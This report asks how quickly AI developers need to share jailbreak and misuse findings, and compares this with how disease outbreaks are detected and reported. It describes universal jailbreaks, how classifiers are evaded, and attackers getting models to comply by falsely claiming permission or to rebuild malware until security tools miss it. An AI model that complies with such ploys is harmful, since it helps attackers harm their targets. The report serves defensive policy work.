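# How fast must AI labs share misuse and jailbreak discoveries to matter?

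## What has to be shared, and where does the time go?

Companies that build large AI models try to prevent misuse by training the models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and closing the accounts of people they catch. When these safeguards fail, as they sometimes do, the company that notices learns a way past them or the habits of someone looking for one, and its competitors could use that knowledge. People in computer security have long shared this kind of information, and whole industries run Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which competing firms warn each other about attackers and flaws. AI has only the beginnings of such a system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks better sharing second among its priorities and describes each company as learning about attacks and failures mostly by itself.

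A warning is useful only while somebody can still prevent harm with it. The question is therefore largely how many days pass between a discovery at one company and a repair at another, and which of those days could be cut.

### Jailbreaks and misuse findings

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. On the strongest models, it has to get past the model's own training and usually a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The classifiers also evaluate the model's answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an earlier generation that checked answers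 alone was easier to evade.

Developers can make a classifier deliberately overcautious. Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably innocent. Anthropic explains elsewhere that harmful cybersecurity requests are hard to separate from innocent ones in any other way, because scanning a program for flaws is daily work for defenders but can also be the first step of an attack. With the margin in place, some jailbreaks are of little use because they only unblock requests in that band.

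More serious jailbreaks reach behaviour the developer meant to block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, while a universal jailbreak, the kind developers fear most, works across a wide range of harmful requests. How wide that range is depends on who is using the term. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* uses it for a jailbreak that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of a prompt from ChatGPT's early days that unlocked hacking, weapons and sexual content. Cunningham and colleagues required an attack to draw out answers to all eight of their target questions, in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. No attacker managed this in more than 1,700 hours of trying. A company told of a "universal" jailbreak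 therefore still has to find out what range of requests it covers.

Neither Anthropic nor CNAS expects anyone to build a model that is immune. The supply of findings will not dry up.

A misuse finding is evidence, such as account patterns, methods or targets, that a person or group is using a model for harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes many. In one, an operator whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware, and rebuild the malware whenever a product detected it. From a case like this, another company could use mundane details such as aliases, web domains, tool names and the structure of the requests.

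Misuse often involves no real jailbreak. Researchers at Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, examined how attackers use AI and found no sophisticated tricks. Mostly the user claimed to have permission and the model complied. So a developer may learn of a jailbreak from a researcher without knowing of anyone who has used it for harm, or may identify someone misusing the model without a jailbreak. A jailbreak finding is useful until developers have fixed their models, while a misuse finding is useful until the people behind the misuse change their accounts and infrastructure.

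### Who can do something about it

A developer, the company that trains a model and controls its safeguards, has the most direct remedies. It can retrain a classifier, ban a user or withdraw the model. Rival developers can do the same for their own models once they know what to test or whom to look for.

Deployers are firms that host a developer's model or build a product on it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for instance, host Anthropic's models on their clouds. A deployer usually cannot change the model's safeguards, but it knows its own customers and can switch off a feature or cancel an access key. Cancelling keys matters when they are stolen. In one criminal case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, attackers stole a company's AI access keys through its software vendors and used one of the keys against other organisations for about three weeks. Such traffic presumably looks legitimate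 to the developer, but the customer can tell that it isn't.

Some firms have several roles. Amazon trains its own models and hosts Anthropic's. It also employed the researchers whose bypass of Claude Fable 5 prompted the US government's order against that model in June 2026.

Governments can give orders, as that episode showed, but CNAS proposes a more routine role for them. It wants US agencies to collect jailbreak reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on models from across the industry and judge how serious they are. Governments can also help likely victims strengthen their defences, which is useful when the model itself is slow to fix.

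### How one company's finding becomes another's problem

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, sell similar models. On 1 March, a user of Alder's model finds a way to phrase requests so that the model helps with breaking into company networks. Alder's monitoring flags the account on 9 March. By 11 March, Alder's staff have reproduced the jailbreak, and on 12 March they ban the user and switch on an improved classifier. On 13 March, the user opens an account with Birch and finds that the same phrasing works there with small changes. Alder tells Birch about the jailbreak on 20 March, and Birch has its own fix running on 24 March. A tutoring company that builds on Birch's model is never told about the jailbreak.

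Here the method transferred and the banned user moved. Either would have been enough to make Alder's discovery Birch's business.

Real cases document the user's side of this fairly well. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the company was increasingly catching people who appeared to use several AI models. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), some of them used ChatGPT to refine phishing automation they wanted to run on the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI also confirmed that one actor it had already disrupted was the same one Anthropic had flagged. OpenAI's later *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted more generally that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. These people were using several models, possibly at the same time, rather than switching after a ban. That is harder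 to defend against, because the second company may have a problem before the first has noticed anything.

A user who is turned away may easily find another model that will help. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. Getting past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, but those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Warnings also can't prevent misuse of models that have no safeguards. Cisco Talos watched one attacker give up on a model with safeguards and switch to an uncensored version, which complied.

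There is less evidence on the method's side. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the industry body through which leading AI developers share safety information, reports in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members have exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks. Members evidently think a rival's jailbreaks are worth having. But a collection makes good test material even if few entries work unchanged on another model, so the exchanges are weak evidence of how often jailbreaks transfer.

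### The chain of milestones

Any incident of this sort has a series of dated milestones, and whether sharing succeeds depends on the time between them. The milestones for Alder and Birch are as follows.

| Milestone | What happens | Date | Lag that ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Someone first uses the jailbreak or begins the misuse | 1 March | |
| Detection | The finder first notices | 9 March | Detection lag: 8 days from emergence |
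| Verification | The finder confirms that the finding is real, reproducible and as serious as claimed | 11 March | Verification lag: 2 days from detection |
| Notification | The finder tells another party who can act | 20 March | Notification lag: 9 days from verification |
| Mitigation at the finder | The finder makes a change that reduces the harm | 12 March | Finder's mitigation lag: 1 day from verification |
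| Mitigation at its peers | Other developers and deployers do the same | 24 March | Peers' mitigation lag: 4 days from notification |

"Reporting lag" is a general term for the time between two milestones, most often from emergence or detection to notification. Alder's lag is 19 days from emergence but 11 from detection, so a figure means little without its endpoints.

The dates in the table are out of order in one place because Alder repaired its own model eight days before it told anyone else. That order is probably realistic. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company's investigators detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Sharing comes last, and happens "when relevant". A company has good reason to fix its own model first, but that doesn't require it to delay telling other labs. If Alder had called Birch on 11 March, and Birch had still needed four days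 for its fix, the user would have had two days with Birch's model instead of eleven.

The date of emergence is the hardest to establish because nobody records it at the time. The company that makes the discovery has to reconstruct the date from old conversations, if it still has them. Anthropic made 30-day retention of customer data a condition of using Fable 5, partly so that it could study jailbreaks afterward. Faster sharing doesn't shorten the first finder's detection lag, but it can greatly shorten everyone else's, because a company that knows what to search for doesn't have to find it by chance.

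Verification is partly technical, but it also requires judging how serious a jailbreak is. The industry had no common scale for this when Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. Without one, two competent teams can reproduce the same jailbreak and still disagree about whether it needs an urgent response. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the FMF had proposed a scale.

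Notification can take the longest, since often nothing requires it. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In it, Anthropic says it hopes other developers will recognise the same patterns on their own platforms. A developer that relied on the published report would have learned of the earliest cases about nine months after Anthropic disrupted them. Anthropic also shared intelligence privately with authorities and industry partners where it thought this appropriate, and those warnings may have gone out much sooner.

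A notice also doesn't fix anything by itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response. That evidence covers all kinds of AI incidents, many of them unrelated to jailbreaks, but it is a good reason to keep the peers' mitigation lag separate from the notification lag. Alder, for example, is not to blame for Birch's four days.

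### Sharing, reporting and responding

People use several terms for these exchanges interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) compares three activities by their timing, direction and purpose to distinguish them.

Information sharing is a continuous, usually voluntary exchange among companies, researchers and governments for collective learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority that a defined event has occurred, made within a set window afterward. It typically runs one way, from company to authority, so that the authority can oversee the industry. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and repairing the damage. It happens in real time, mostly inside the affected company, and who talks to whom depends on the case.

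The FMF insists on the difference between voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting because companies will say less in a sharing group if joining it can trigger a legal duty to report. It would rather leave near-misses and early signals to voluntary channels and keep mandatory reports for events that meet a precise definition. The FMF represents the companies that would have to file those reports, so its preference for narrow duties should be discounted slightly. According to its slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it runs a voluntary sharing agreement among its members and takes no part in mandatory reporting.

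The distinction is sound, but none of the three categories clearly covers an urgent warning between competitors, which is the kind that matters most here. Alder's call to Birch is information sharing in that it goes from one peer to another, but information sharing is continuous and has no deadline, and this warning loses value by the day. Incident reporting has a deadline, but the report goes to an authority, which may or may not pass it on to Birch. Incident response is fast enough, but the FMF lists its participants as internal teams and affected parties, and Birch was not affected until 13 March.

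Public health researchers have studied a similar problem for much longer. They have decades of outbreaks with dated milestones, from the first case through detection and laboratory confirmation to the notice that reaches the World Health Organization (WHO), so they can measure which delays have shrunk. The International Health Regulations (IHR), the treaty rules for reporting health emergencies to the WHO, require a country to report an event within 24 hours of judging that it qualifies. Countries and AI developers both have reasons to keep quiet. South Africa faced travel bans within days of announcing the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and a developer that discloses a serious jailbreak can reasonably fear losing customers or its licence to sell. The comparison is limited because a virus spreads without anyone intending it to, while a jailbreak spreads when someone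 copies it or works it out again. A developer can also repair a model it hosts for all of its users at once, which no health ministry can do for a population.

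## How long do disease outbreaks take to be detected and reported?

Between 1996 and 2014, the typical outbreak on the WHO's public record was discovered about three weeks after it started and announced about a month after it started. In newer studies, detection takes days. Reporting has sped up less, and in Africa it slowed for a few years.

All of these figures are lags between dated milestones, like those for Alder and Birch. Researchers define the milestones differently, so two studies of "notification" can measure quite different things.

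### The worldwide record

The WHO publishes notices of serious outbreaks in Disease Outbreak News. *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) used the notices from 1996 to 2009 to make the first worldwide estimate of how detection and reporting lags had changed. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) repeated the work with five more years of data.

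Both teams dated each outbreak's start, discovery and public communication. The start was when the first known patient fell ill or sought care. Discovery was the first sign of the outbreak in any record, such as a laboratory result, an official alert or a hospital visit. Public communication was the first public report, whether from the WHO, a local official or a service that scans world news for outbreaks. In the original 281 outbreaks, the median time from start to discovery was 23 days, and from start to public communication it was 32 days.

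Counting a hospital visit as discovery can make discovery look faster than it was, because the doctor may not have recognised the disease. Announcement could come long after discovery. Kluberg and colleagues note that the first reports of SARS in 2003 came more than two months after the first cases were discovered, when over 300 people in China already had the disease.

Chan and colleagues found that outbreak discovery and public communication both became faster over time. The daily chance that somebody would discover a still undiscovered outbreak was 7.3% higher for outbreaks that began one year later (a hazard ratio of 1.073). The equivalent increase for public communication was 6.2% (a hazard ratio of 1.062).

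Suppose an undiscovered outbreak has a 3% chance of being discovered each day. Half of all such outbreaks will be discovered within 22.8 days. For outbreaks that begin a year later, the daily chance is 3.22% and the median is 21.2 days, about a day and a half shorter. If the daily chance keeps growing at the same rate, after 13 years it would be 7.5% and the median would be about nine days. Actual progress was much less even. Of the WHO's six regions, only the Western Pacific had a statistically significant improvement in discovery on its own.

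Kluberg and colleagues compared outbreaks before and after June 2007, when the revised International Health Regulations took effect, and found a hazard ratio of 1.84 for discovery. They mistakenly describe this as an 84% reduction in delay. If the daily chance of discovery is constant within each period, a ratio of 1.84 shortens the median delay by about 46%, and an 84% reduction would require a ratio above 6. The percentage increase in the hazard is close to the percentage reduction in delay only when the ratio is near 1. They also found a larger difference when they split the data at 2005, two years before the rules applied, so the rules can't explain all of the improvement.

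Adding the extra years increased the sample to 347 outbreaks. The median time to discovery was now 20 days, but public communication still took 32. Laboratory confirmation took a median of 36 days and the WHO's own notice took 49. The yearly improvement fell to 5.5% for discovery and 2.5% for public communication. Those averages include the faster progress of the early years, so there was probably little improvement in the last five. Some of the change may have occurred because the second team also searched the web and the medical literature for missing start and discovery dates.

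The longest delays became rarer. Before 2007, about two or three outbreaks a year went undiscovered for more than 102 days. Afterward, none in the sample did. Announcements that took more than 117 days fell from 2.4 a year to 0.75. Reducing these long delays may matter more for preventing harm than cutting a few days off the median.

Worldwide averages also depend on where the outbreaks happen. The median time to discovery was 27 days in Africa and 5 in the Western Pacific, so discovery looks faster in a year with many Western Pacific outbreaks. Differences between countries can be larger still. *Factors influencing the timeliness of reporting highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreaks* (2026), a study of bird flu in Europe, gives a hazard ratio of 4.2 for the fastest-reporting country and 0.25 for one of the slowest. Expected reporting times differed between countries by a factor of up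 to eight.

Neither worldwide study included deliberate releases of a disease, which would have been the closest parallel to AI misuse. People who misuse a model often try to avoid detection, and an ordinary outbreak has no such person behind it. This could make misuse harder to detect than the outbreaks in these studies, although AI developers have records of every conversation on their own service, and no health ministry has records that complete for its patients.

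### Faster detection and slower notification in Africa

*Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens et al., 2020) studied 296 outbreaks that African countries reported to the WHO between 2017 and 2019. It counted an outbreak as detected when national authorities heard of it, and as notified when the country told the WHO. The time to detection and the time to notification moved in opposite directions.

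| Year the outbreak began | Median days from onset to detection | Median days from detection to notification |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 14 | 1 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 |
| 2019 | 4 | 4 |

Both trends remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of disease, national income, health spending and several other factors. On any given day in 2019, authorities were 2.6 times as likely as in 2017 to detect a previously undetected outbreak, but countries were only 0.4 times as likely to report one they had detected.

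The WHO was probably still hearing about outbreaks sooner overall in 2019 than in 2017. The median time to detect an outbreak fell by ten days, while the median time from detection to telling the WHO rose by three days, to four. Medians of separate steps don't strictly add up, but the rough totals are 15 days in 2017 and 8 in 2019. The four-day median doesn't prove that countries were breaking the IHR's 24-hour rule, because the 24 hours start when a country has assessed an event, which can be some time after it detects one.

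Part of the improvement in detection comes from when the study ended. If an outbreak began in November 2019, it is in the data if the WHO learned of it within a week, but not if the WHO learned of it in February 2020. The final year therefore has too large a share of quick detections. This can't explain much of the drop from 14 days to 7 between 2017 and 2018, since slow cases from 2018 had at least another year to appear, but it makes the last drop, from 7 days to 4, less certain.

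The data on how long outbreaks took to end have a similar problem. Outbreaks ended no faster in 2019 than in 2017 once the researchers' model allowed for the 29 that were still going when the study closed, even though the unadjusted median fell from 131 days to 45. Anyone who measures how quickly developers deal with recent jailbreaks will have the same difficulty, because the slow cases will not have finished yet.

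The newest regional figures don't show that countries have reversed the slowdown of 2017 to 2019, although they look better on notification. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) examined 83 African outbreaks from 2024 and found a median of 4 days for detection and less than 24 hours for notification. It counted detection as complete when the first patient reached a health facility, and notification as complete when the country's own national authorities heard about the outbreak, so the figures exclude the WHO's part of the process.

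### Do slower reports go with worse outbreaks?

None of this shows that the delays did any damage. Resolve to Save Lives' *Association between timeliness of detection, notification and response and the magnitude, severity* (2025) compares delays with outcomes in 84 outbreaks in Uganda between 2017 and 2022. Outbreaks that health workers detected late had more cases and deaths and lasted longer. Surprisingly, outbreaks that they were slow to report had fewer cases and deaths. The time to the first response had no statistically significant association with any of these outcomes.

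Resolve to Save Lives, a health organisation that worked on the study with partners, attributes the second result to people reporting large and severe outbreaks faster. This reverse causation is a better explanation than the literal reading, which is that faster reporting makes outbreaks worse and health workers should wait before telling anyone.

Health workers tend to report severe outbreaks faster. A district officer might phone the ministry within an hour of detecting a haemorrhagic fever that has killed four people in one village, but send in a form at the end of the week if a few children have a rash. The fever outbreak will very likely kill more people. A researcher who compares dozens of such outbreaks will therefore find that faster notification goes with more deaths, even though it doesn't cause them.

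Data from Thailand fit this explanation, since more dangerous diseases were reported faster. Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, looked at 1,435 health events there. Authorities learned of 73% of all events within a day of detection, and of 95% of those involving diseases that Thai law classes as dangerous. Some of the difference is due to the law itself, which requires notice of those diseases within three hours.

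The Ugandan study therefore can't show whether fast notification saves lives. Even if it saves many, it could still be associated with worse outcomes, because people hurry to report the worst outbreaks. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to compare outbreaks that were equally severe on the day of detection, or find delays unrelated to severity, such as those caused by a failed phone network.

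A further limit, which matters more for AI, is that the study measures only cases and deaths in the same outbreak, whereas a warning can also protect people elsewhere. When Ebola disease reached Uganda from the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2026, informal advance word of suspected cases across the border helped Uganda detect its own cases, according to *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026). A study of the Congolese outbreak's size would miss that benefit. Likewise, most of the benefit of Alder's call is on Birch's platform.

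The detection result is more believable because the obvious bias would produce the opposite result. Large outbreaks are easier to notice, so early detection should go with more cases, but in the Ugandan data it goes with fewer. The direction of the association is probably right, but its size is hard to trust because two things may exaggerate it. An outbreak that goes undetected for a month has lasted at least a month, so a longer detection delay partly guarantees a longer outbreak. Small outbreaks that die out before anyone notices are also missing from the data, so the late detections on record are mostly of outbreaks that grew.

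The Ugandan result for response time wasn't significant, but it came from 84 very different outbreaks, so it is weak evidence that speed doesn't matter. *Timing of outbreak-triggered unit-wide screening and COVID-19 outbreak size* used a larger and more uniform sample of 707 COVID-19 outbreaks in care facilities in Okinawa, Japan, between April and September 2022. Facilities that waited three days or more after recognising an outbreak to test the whole unit had outbreaks about 44% larger than those that tested on the same day, after adjustment for vaccination, facility type and other factors. Delays of one or two days made no clear difference. This study is also observational, and well-run homes may both test quickly and control infections better, but it is still a reason not to conclude from the Ugandan result that slow responses do no harm.

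### The 7-1-7 target

Resolve to Save Lives proposed the 7-1-7 target, which allows 7 days to detect an outbreak, 1 day to notify the authorities and 7 days to complete the early response. According to *Strengthening Outbreak Detection in Africa to Achieve the 7-1-7 Global Framework* (Jean Louis, Nichols and colleagues, 2025), the WHO made 7-1-7 the main measure in its 2023 guidance for reviewing how countries handle outbreaks, and the WHO's African office has also adopted it as a target.

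*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) gives the scoring rules. For a disease that isn't normally present in a country, timing starts when the first linked patient develops symptoms. For one that is always present, it starts when cases rise above the usual level by a predetermined amount. Detection is the date any source or system first records the event, and notification is the date somebody reports it to a public health authority responsible for acting on it.

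The last 7 days cover seven actions:

- starting an investigation
- analysing the spread and the risk
- confirming the cause in a laboratory
- treating patients and preventing infection in health facilities
- beginning countermeasures in the community
- informing the public
- setting up coordination

Only the date of the last applicable action counts, so one slow action causes a failure even if the other six are quick. An event meets the full target only if it meets all three limits.

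In Uganda's 2026 outbreak, for example, officials traced the first infected person's entry into the country to 8 May. A community leader alerted the head of the health service on 14 May, and formal notification followed the same day. The last of the seven actions was complete on 16 May. Uganda passed, with 6 days for detection, less than 1 day for notification and 2 days for response.

Bochner and colleagues scored 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, and only 11 met the full 7-1-7 target. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection* reports results for 58 events in Cambodia between January 2023 and July 2025. The Thai data, which cover January 2024 to June 2025, are by far the largest set.

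| Study | Events | Detected within 7 days | Notified within 1 day | Response completed within 7 days | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bochner and colleagues, five countries | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection*, Cambodia | 58 | 62% | 88% | 86% | 48% |
| Watakulsin and colleagues, Thailand | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

The rows don't form a trend or a fair ranking, because officials in the five countries chose serious events that represented the risks they faced, while Thailand scored every event that met its national criteria for a health threat. Thailand's median event was detected on the day it emerged. The Thai row does show how quickly small failure rates accumulate over a chain of steps. If a country passes each of three independent steps four times in five, it passes all three only about half the time.

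In the five countries, health workers took at least one response action within a day of notification in 80% of events, but completed all the actions within a week in just under half. The true completion rate may be lower. When the date for one of the seven actions was missing, the researchers used the latest date they had, so an action taken much later but not recorded would not have lowered the rate.

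The median time to notification in the five countries was zero days, but that figure and the African figures from 2019 measure different steps. A nurse who tells the district health office has met the "1" in the 7-1-7 target, whereas Impouma and colleagues measured how long a national government took to tell the WHO. At an AI company, the nurse's report would be equivalent to an analyst telling the company's own security team. Telling a rival developer is more like a government telling the WHO, so the four-day median is the better guide to how long that takes.

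The Ugandan study is decent support for the seven-day detection target in 7-1-7, but the one-day notification and seven-day response targets need other evidence. The study found the opposite of the expected association for notification and no significant association for response. Resolve to Save Lives nevertheless concluded that the study reinforces the value of 7-1-7.

### Uncertain dates and missing outbreaks

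Every lag in these studies depends on a start date that investigators worked out afterward, and that date often moves back as they find earlier cases. *The geography of waiting* (2026) gives two examples. Uganda confirmed its first case of Sudan virus disease on 20 September 2022, and investigators later traced symptoms back to 8 August. The first patient in the West African Ebola epidemic is now thought to have died on 28 December 2013, almost three months before the WHO heard about the outbreak on 23 March 2014.

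Kluberg and colleagues believe that their estimated dates, if anything, make the lags look too long, and that the error was consistent enough not to affect the trend. The second claim is reasonable, but the first is doubtful for start dates, because later investigation usually moves them earlier and lengthens the lag. A country that investigates thoroughly can therefore show a longer lag than one that stops at the first patient it finds.

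Sometimes the start date is also a matter of choice. For the 2026 Ebola outbreak, Akem and Oben (2026), in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, measured the Congolese detection lag from three start dates to the first positive laboratory result on 14 May. The lag was 20 days from the first known symptoms, 9 from the first signal in the community and 6 from the official alert. Uganda's lag was also 6 days, counted from when the virus crossed the border. That start date is fair for testing Uganda's health system, which could not have detected the virus before it arrived, but it greatly understates how long the virus had been spreading in the region. Birch would face the same choice, because the jailbreak emerged on 1 March but the user only arrived on Birch's platform on 13 March. Counting from the earlier date would make Birch's lag 12 days longer.

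Many outbreak records lack the dates needed to calculate these delays. Impouma and colleagues could calculate detection times for only 184 of their 296 outbreaks, and notification times for 232. In *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies*, which covers Uganda from 2018 to 2022, 82 of 129 eligible outbreaks had complete documentation. Watakulsin and colleagues included any Thai event with dates for at least one of the three lags, so their percentages for each lag may cover different sets of events.

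The gaps in the data are probably not random, so they could bias the estimates as well as make them less precise. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, a study of Liberia, has scores for 134 of 138 events. Officials left the other four, one yellow fever outbreak and three mpox outbreaks, unscored mainly because Liberia lacked the laboratory supplies and had to send samples abroad. The measurement of delay therefore left out events with severe delays. Four events don't change Liberia's overall result much, but in a dataset where a third of the dates are missing, the same practice could make a slow system look acceptable.

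The largest gap in these studies is unreported outbreaks. Each study starts from a list of known events, which omits outbreaks that ended unnoticed or that a government concealed. Six of the African Region's 47 countries reported no outbreak that began between 2017 and 2019. Some of them may have had none, but it would be surprising if that were true of all six.

Nobody knows how many outbreaks are never detected, but including them could make the median time to detection much longer. Across all three years of the African study, the median was 8 days, and a quarter of outbreaks took 28 days or more. If there was also one undetected outbreak for every two in the study, then half of all outbreaks either took at least 28 days to detect or were never detected, so the median would be 28 days.

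## What makes outbreak reports faster or slower?

A country may report an outbreak late because no rule requires it to report quickly, because it can't identify the disease, because it fears losing trade, or because nobody outside the government knows about it. There is evidence for all four explanations, but most of it is correlations and single cases.

### Legal deadlines

Under the IHR, a national government must be able to assess a report of an urgent event within 48 hours, and if the event qualifies, it must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A report that reaches the health ministry on Monday morning should reach the WHO by Thursday morning. Where practicable, countries must also tell the WHO within 24 hours about evidence of a risk outside their territory, such as an infected traveller arriving from abroad.

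To decide whether an event qualifies, officials answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A government must report an event if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, it must report even a single case, without going through the questions. Because one question is about travel and trade, the events a government is most tempted to keep quiet about are also more likely to be the ones it must report.

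A government can be slow without breaking these rules. Local health workers must report "immediately", but the rules give them no limit in hours. The 48-hour limit appears in a list of abilities that countries must develop. National procedures can also add steps. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* repeats the 24-hour limit but also requires the health department to sign off each notification, which is a sensible check if someone is available to do it at weekends.

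Other countries at risk may also learn of an outbreak later than the WHO does. The WHO generally isn't allowed to share a country's notification with all other countries until it has met certain conditions, such as confirming international spread, declaring an international emergency or finding that the country can't contain the disease. Under a similar rule, Birch might have heard about Alder's jailbreak only after the banned user had arrived on Birch's platform.

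Countries agreed to amend the IHR in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most of them on 19 September 2025. Both deadlines stayed the same, but the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which marks every change in the text, shows that some of the surrounding language became firmer. A country with too little information to answer the four questions now "should", rather than "may", keep the WHO informed. If a country refuses the WHO's help, the WHO now "should" share what it knows with other countries, but only when the size of the risk justifies it.

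The amendments did not add a penalty for reporting late. A new committee will oversee how countries apply the rules, but it must be "non-punitive". Countries also rejected a proposed early alert for events that fall short of an international emergency. Eleven countries, including the United States, Germany and Brazil, rejected the amendments, seven of them because they needed parliamentary approval first.

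It is hard to show that the 2005 revision of the IHR, which created the present deadlines, made reports faster. If the deadlines worked, reporting should have improved more than discovery, but Kluberg and colleagues found the opposite. Discovery became clearly faster after the revision took effect in June 2007, while the hazard ratio for public communication was 1.18 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.49), which is compatible with either no change or a useful improvement. This is an indirect test, because public communication isn't the same as notifying the WHO. The revision also told countries to build better surveillance, which could explain part of the faster discovery. But some of the improvement came before the rules applied, and some governments may have prepared early or been frightened by SARS in 2003.

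Tsai, Tseng and colleagues (2013), in *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks*, are more confident that the revision helped. They compared the dates on which the WHO and ProMED-mail first reported the same flu outbreaks. ProMED-mail is a non-governmental network that publishes reports from individuals and the media without waiting for official clearance. In 2003 it was ahead of the WHO by an average of 17.9 days. Its average lead fell to 4.3 days in 2004 and stayed between about 3 and 5 days each year until 2009. Almost all of the change therefore came before countries adopted the revised rules in May 2005, which makes SARS a better explanation for it than the law.

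National laws may work better than the IHR because a government has more power over its own hospitals than the WHO has over governments. Thailand's three-hour rule may be an example.

### Laboratories and staff

In 2017, yellow fever outbreaks became more frequent in Nigeria. According to Prevent Epidemics, only four Nigerian laboratories could test for the disease, and many samples had to go to Côte d'Ivoire. This caused long delays in detection and notification. Nigeria's disease control agency identified the problem by tracking how long each step took, and added three laboratories to its network.

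The new laboratories plausibly helped, since a ministry can't confirm much while it waits for a foreign laboratory. The case is good evidence that missing laboratories slow reports, but weaker evidence of how much time new ones save, because Prevent Epidemics gives no figures for the delay before and after they opened.

Even a wealthy country may lack the right test, particularly for a new disease. Saudi Arabia announced its first case of Middle East respiratory syndrome about three months after the patient sought medical help. Kluberg and colleagues attribute the delay to the lack of a definitive laboratory diagnosis. In Guinea, doctors did not initially diagnose the first Ebola cases of the West African epidemic, and the virus reached the capital before control measures began.

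Statistical studies are less consistent. Kluberg and colleagues found that countries whose position in the United Nations' human development ranking had improved most since 1990 discovered outbreaks fastest. Within Africa, however, Impouma and colleagues found no significant association between national income and time to notification. The median was 3 days in low-income countries and 2 days in richer ones. Health spending made no clear difference either, but they measured it as a share of the economy. That is a weak test of capacity, because a poor country can spend a large share and still have few laboratories.

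The type of disease mattered much more for detection. In the same African data, authorities took a median of 2 days to detect outbreaks of diseases spread by food or water, and 28 days for vaccine-preventable diseases. Impouma and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the rules for declaring an outbreak. One confirmed case of cholera is enough, whereas most vaccine-preventable diseases require several cases over a period of time. Most countries also relied on weekly reports from health facilities, which miss people who don't go to a facility. Some of the 26-day difference is therefore due to the design of the surveillance system. A country could reduce it without buying equipment, but it would have more false alarms.

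### What an honest country stands to lose

A government that finds an outbreak may weigh the cost of reporting it against the cost of staying silent. Suppose a report would lead other countries to impose travel and trade restrictions costing the government $100 million, but would also bring $20 million in medical aid, for a net cost of $80 million. Silence costs nothing if nobody finds out. If the news gets out anyway, the government faces the same restrictions, receives no aid and loses another $50 million because the outbreak has grown and its partners no longer trust it, for a total of $150 million. With these numbers, silence is cheaper on average if the chance of the news getting out is below 53%.

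Milder restrictions would change the decision considerably. If the restrictions cost $40 million instead of $100 million, reporting would be cheaper whenever the chance of exposure was above 22%. Increasing the aid to $60 million, with restrictions still at $100 million, would lower the threshold to 27%.

Some restrictions can encourage reporting. If other countries impose $30 million of restrictions on a country merely because they suspect an outbreak there, the chance of exposure at which reporting becomes worthwhile falls from 53% to 42% in the original example. Better laboratories can discourage reporting, because a confirmed outbreak may frighten trading partners more than a suspected one. If confirmation raises the cost of restrictions to $140 million, the threshold is 63%. The government may then prefer not to test, especially as the IHR's 24-hour reporting deadline starts only after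 an assessment.

The calculation leaves out the people who fall ill while the government waits. A decent government would count them, and many governments do report promptly even when doing so harms their own interests. But the calculation shows why a deadline without a penalty may achieve little when restrictions are expensive and a delay is unlikely to be discovered.

Tsai and colleagues attribute China's initial delay in releasing information about SARS to fear of the political and economic consequences. The travel bans against South Africa in 2021 show that such fears can be realistic. These two cases don't show how often governments delay reports for this reason, or for how long.

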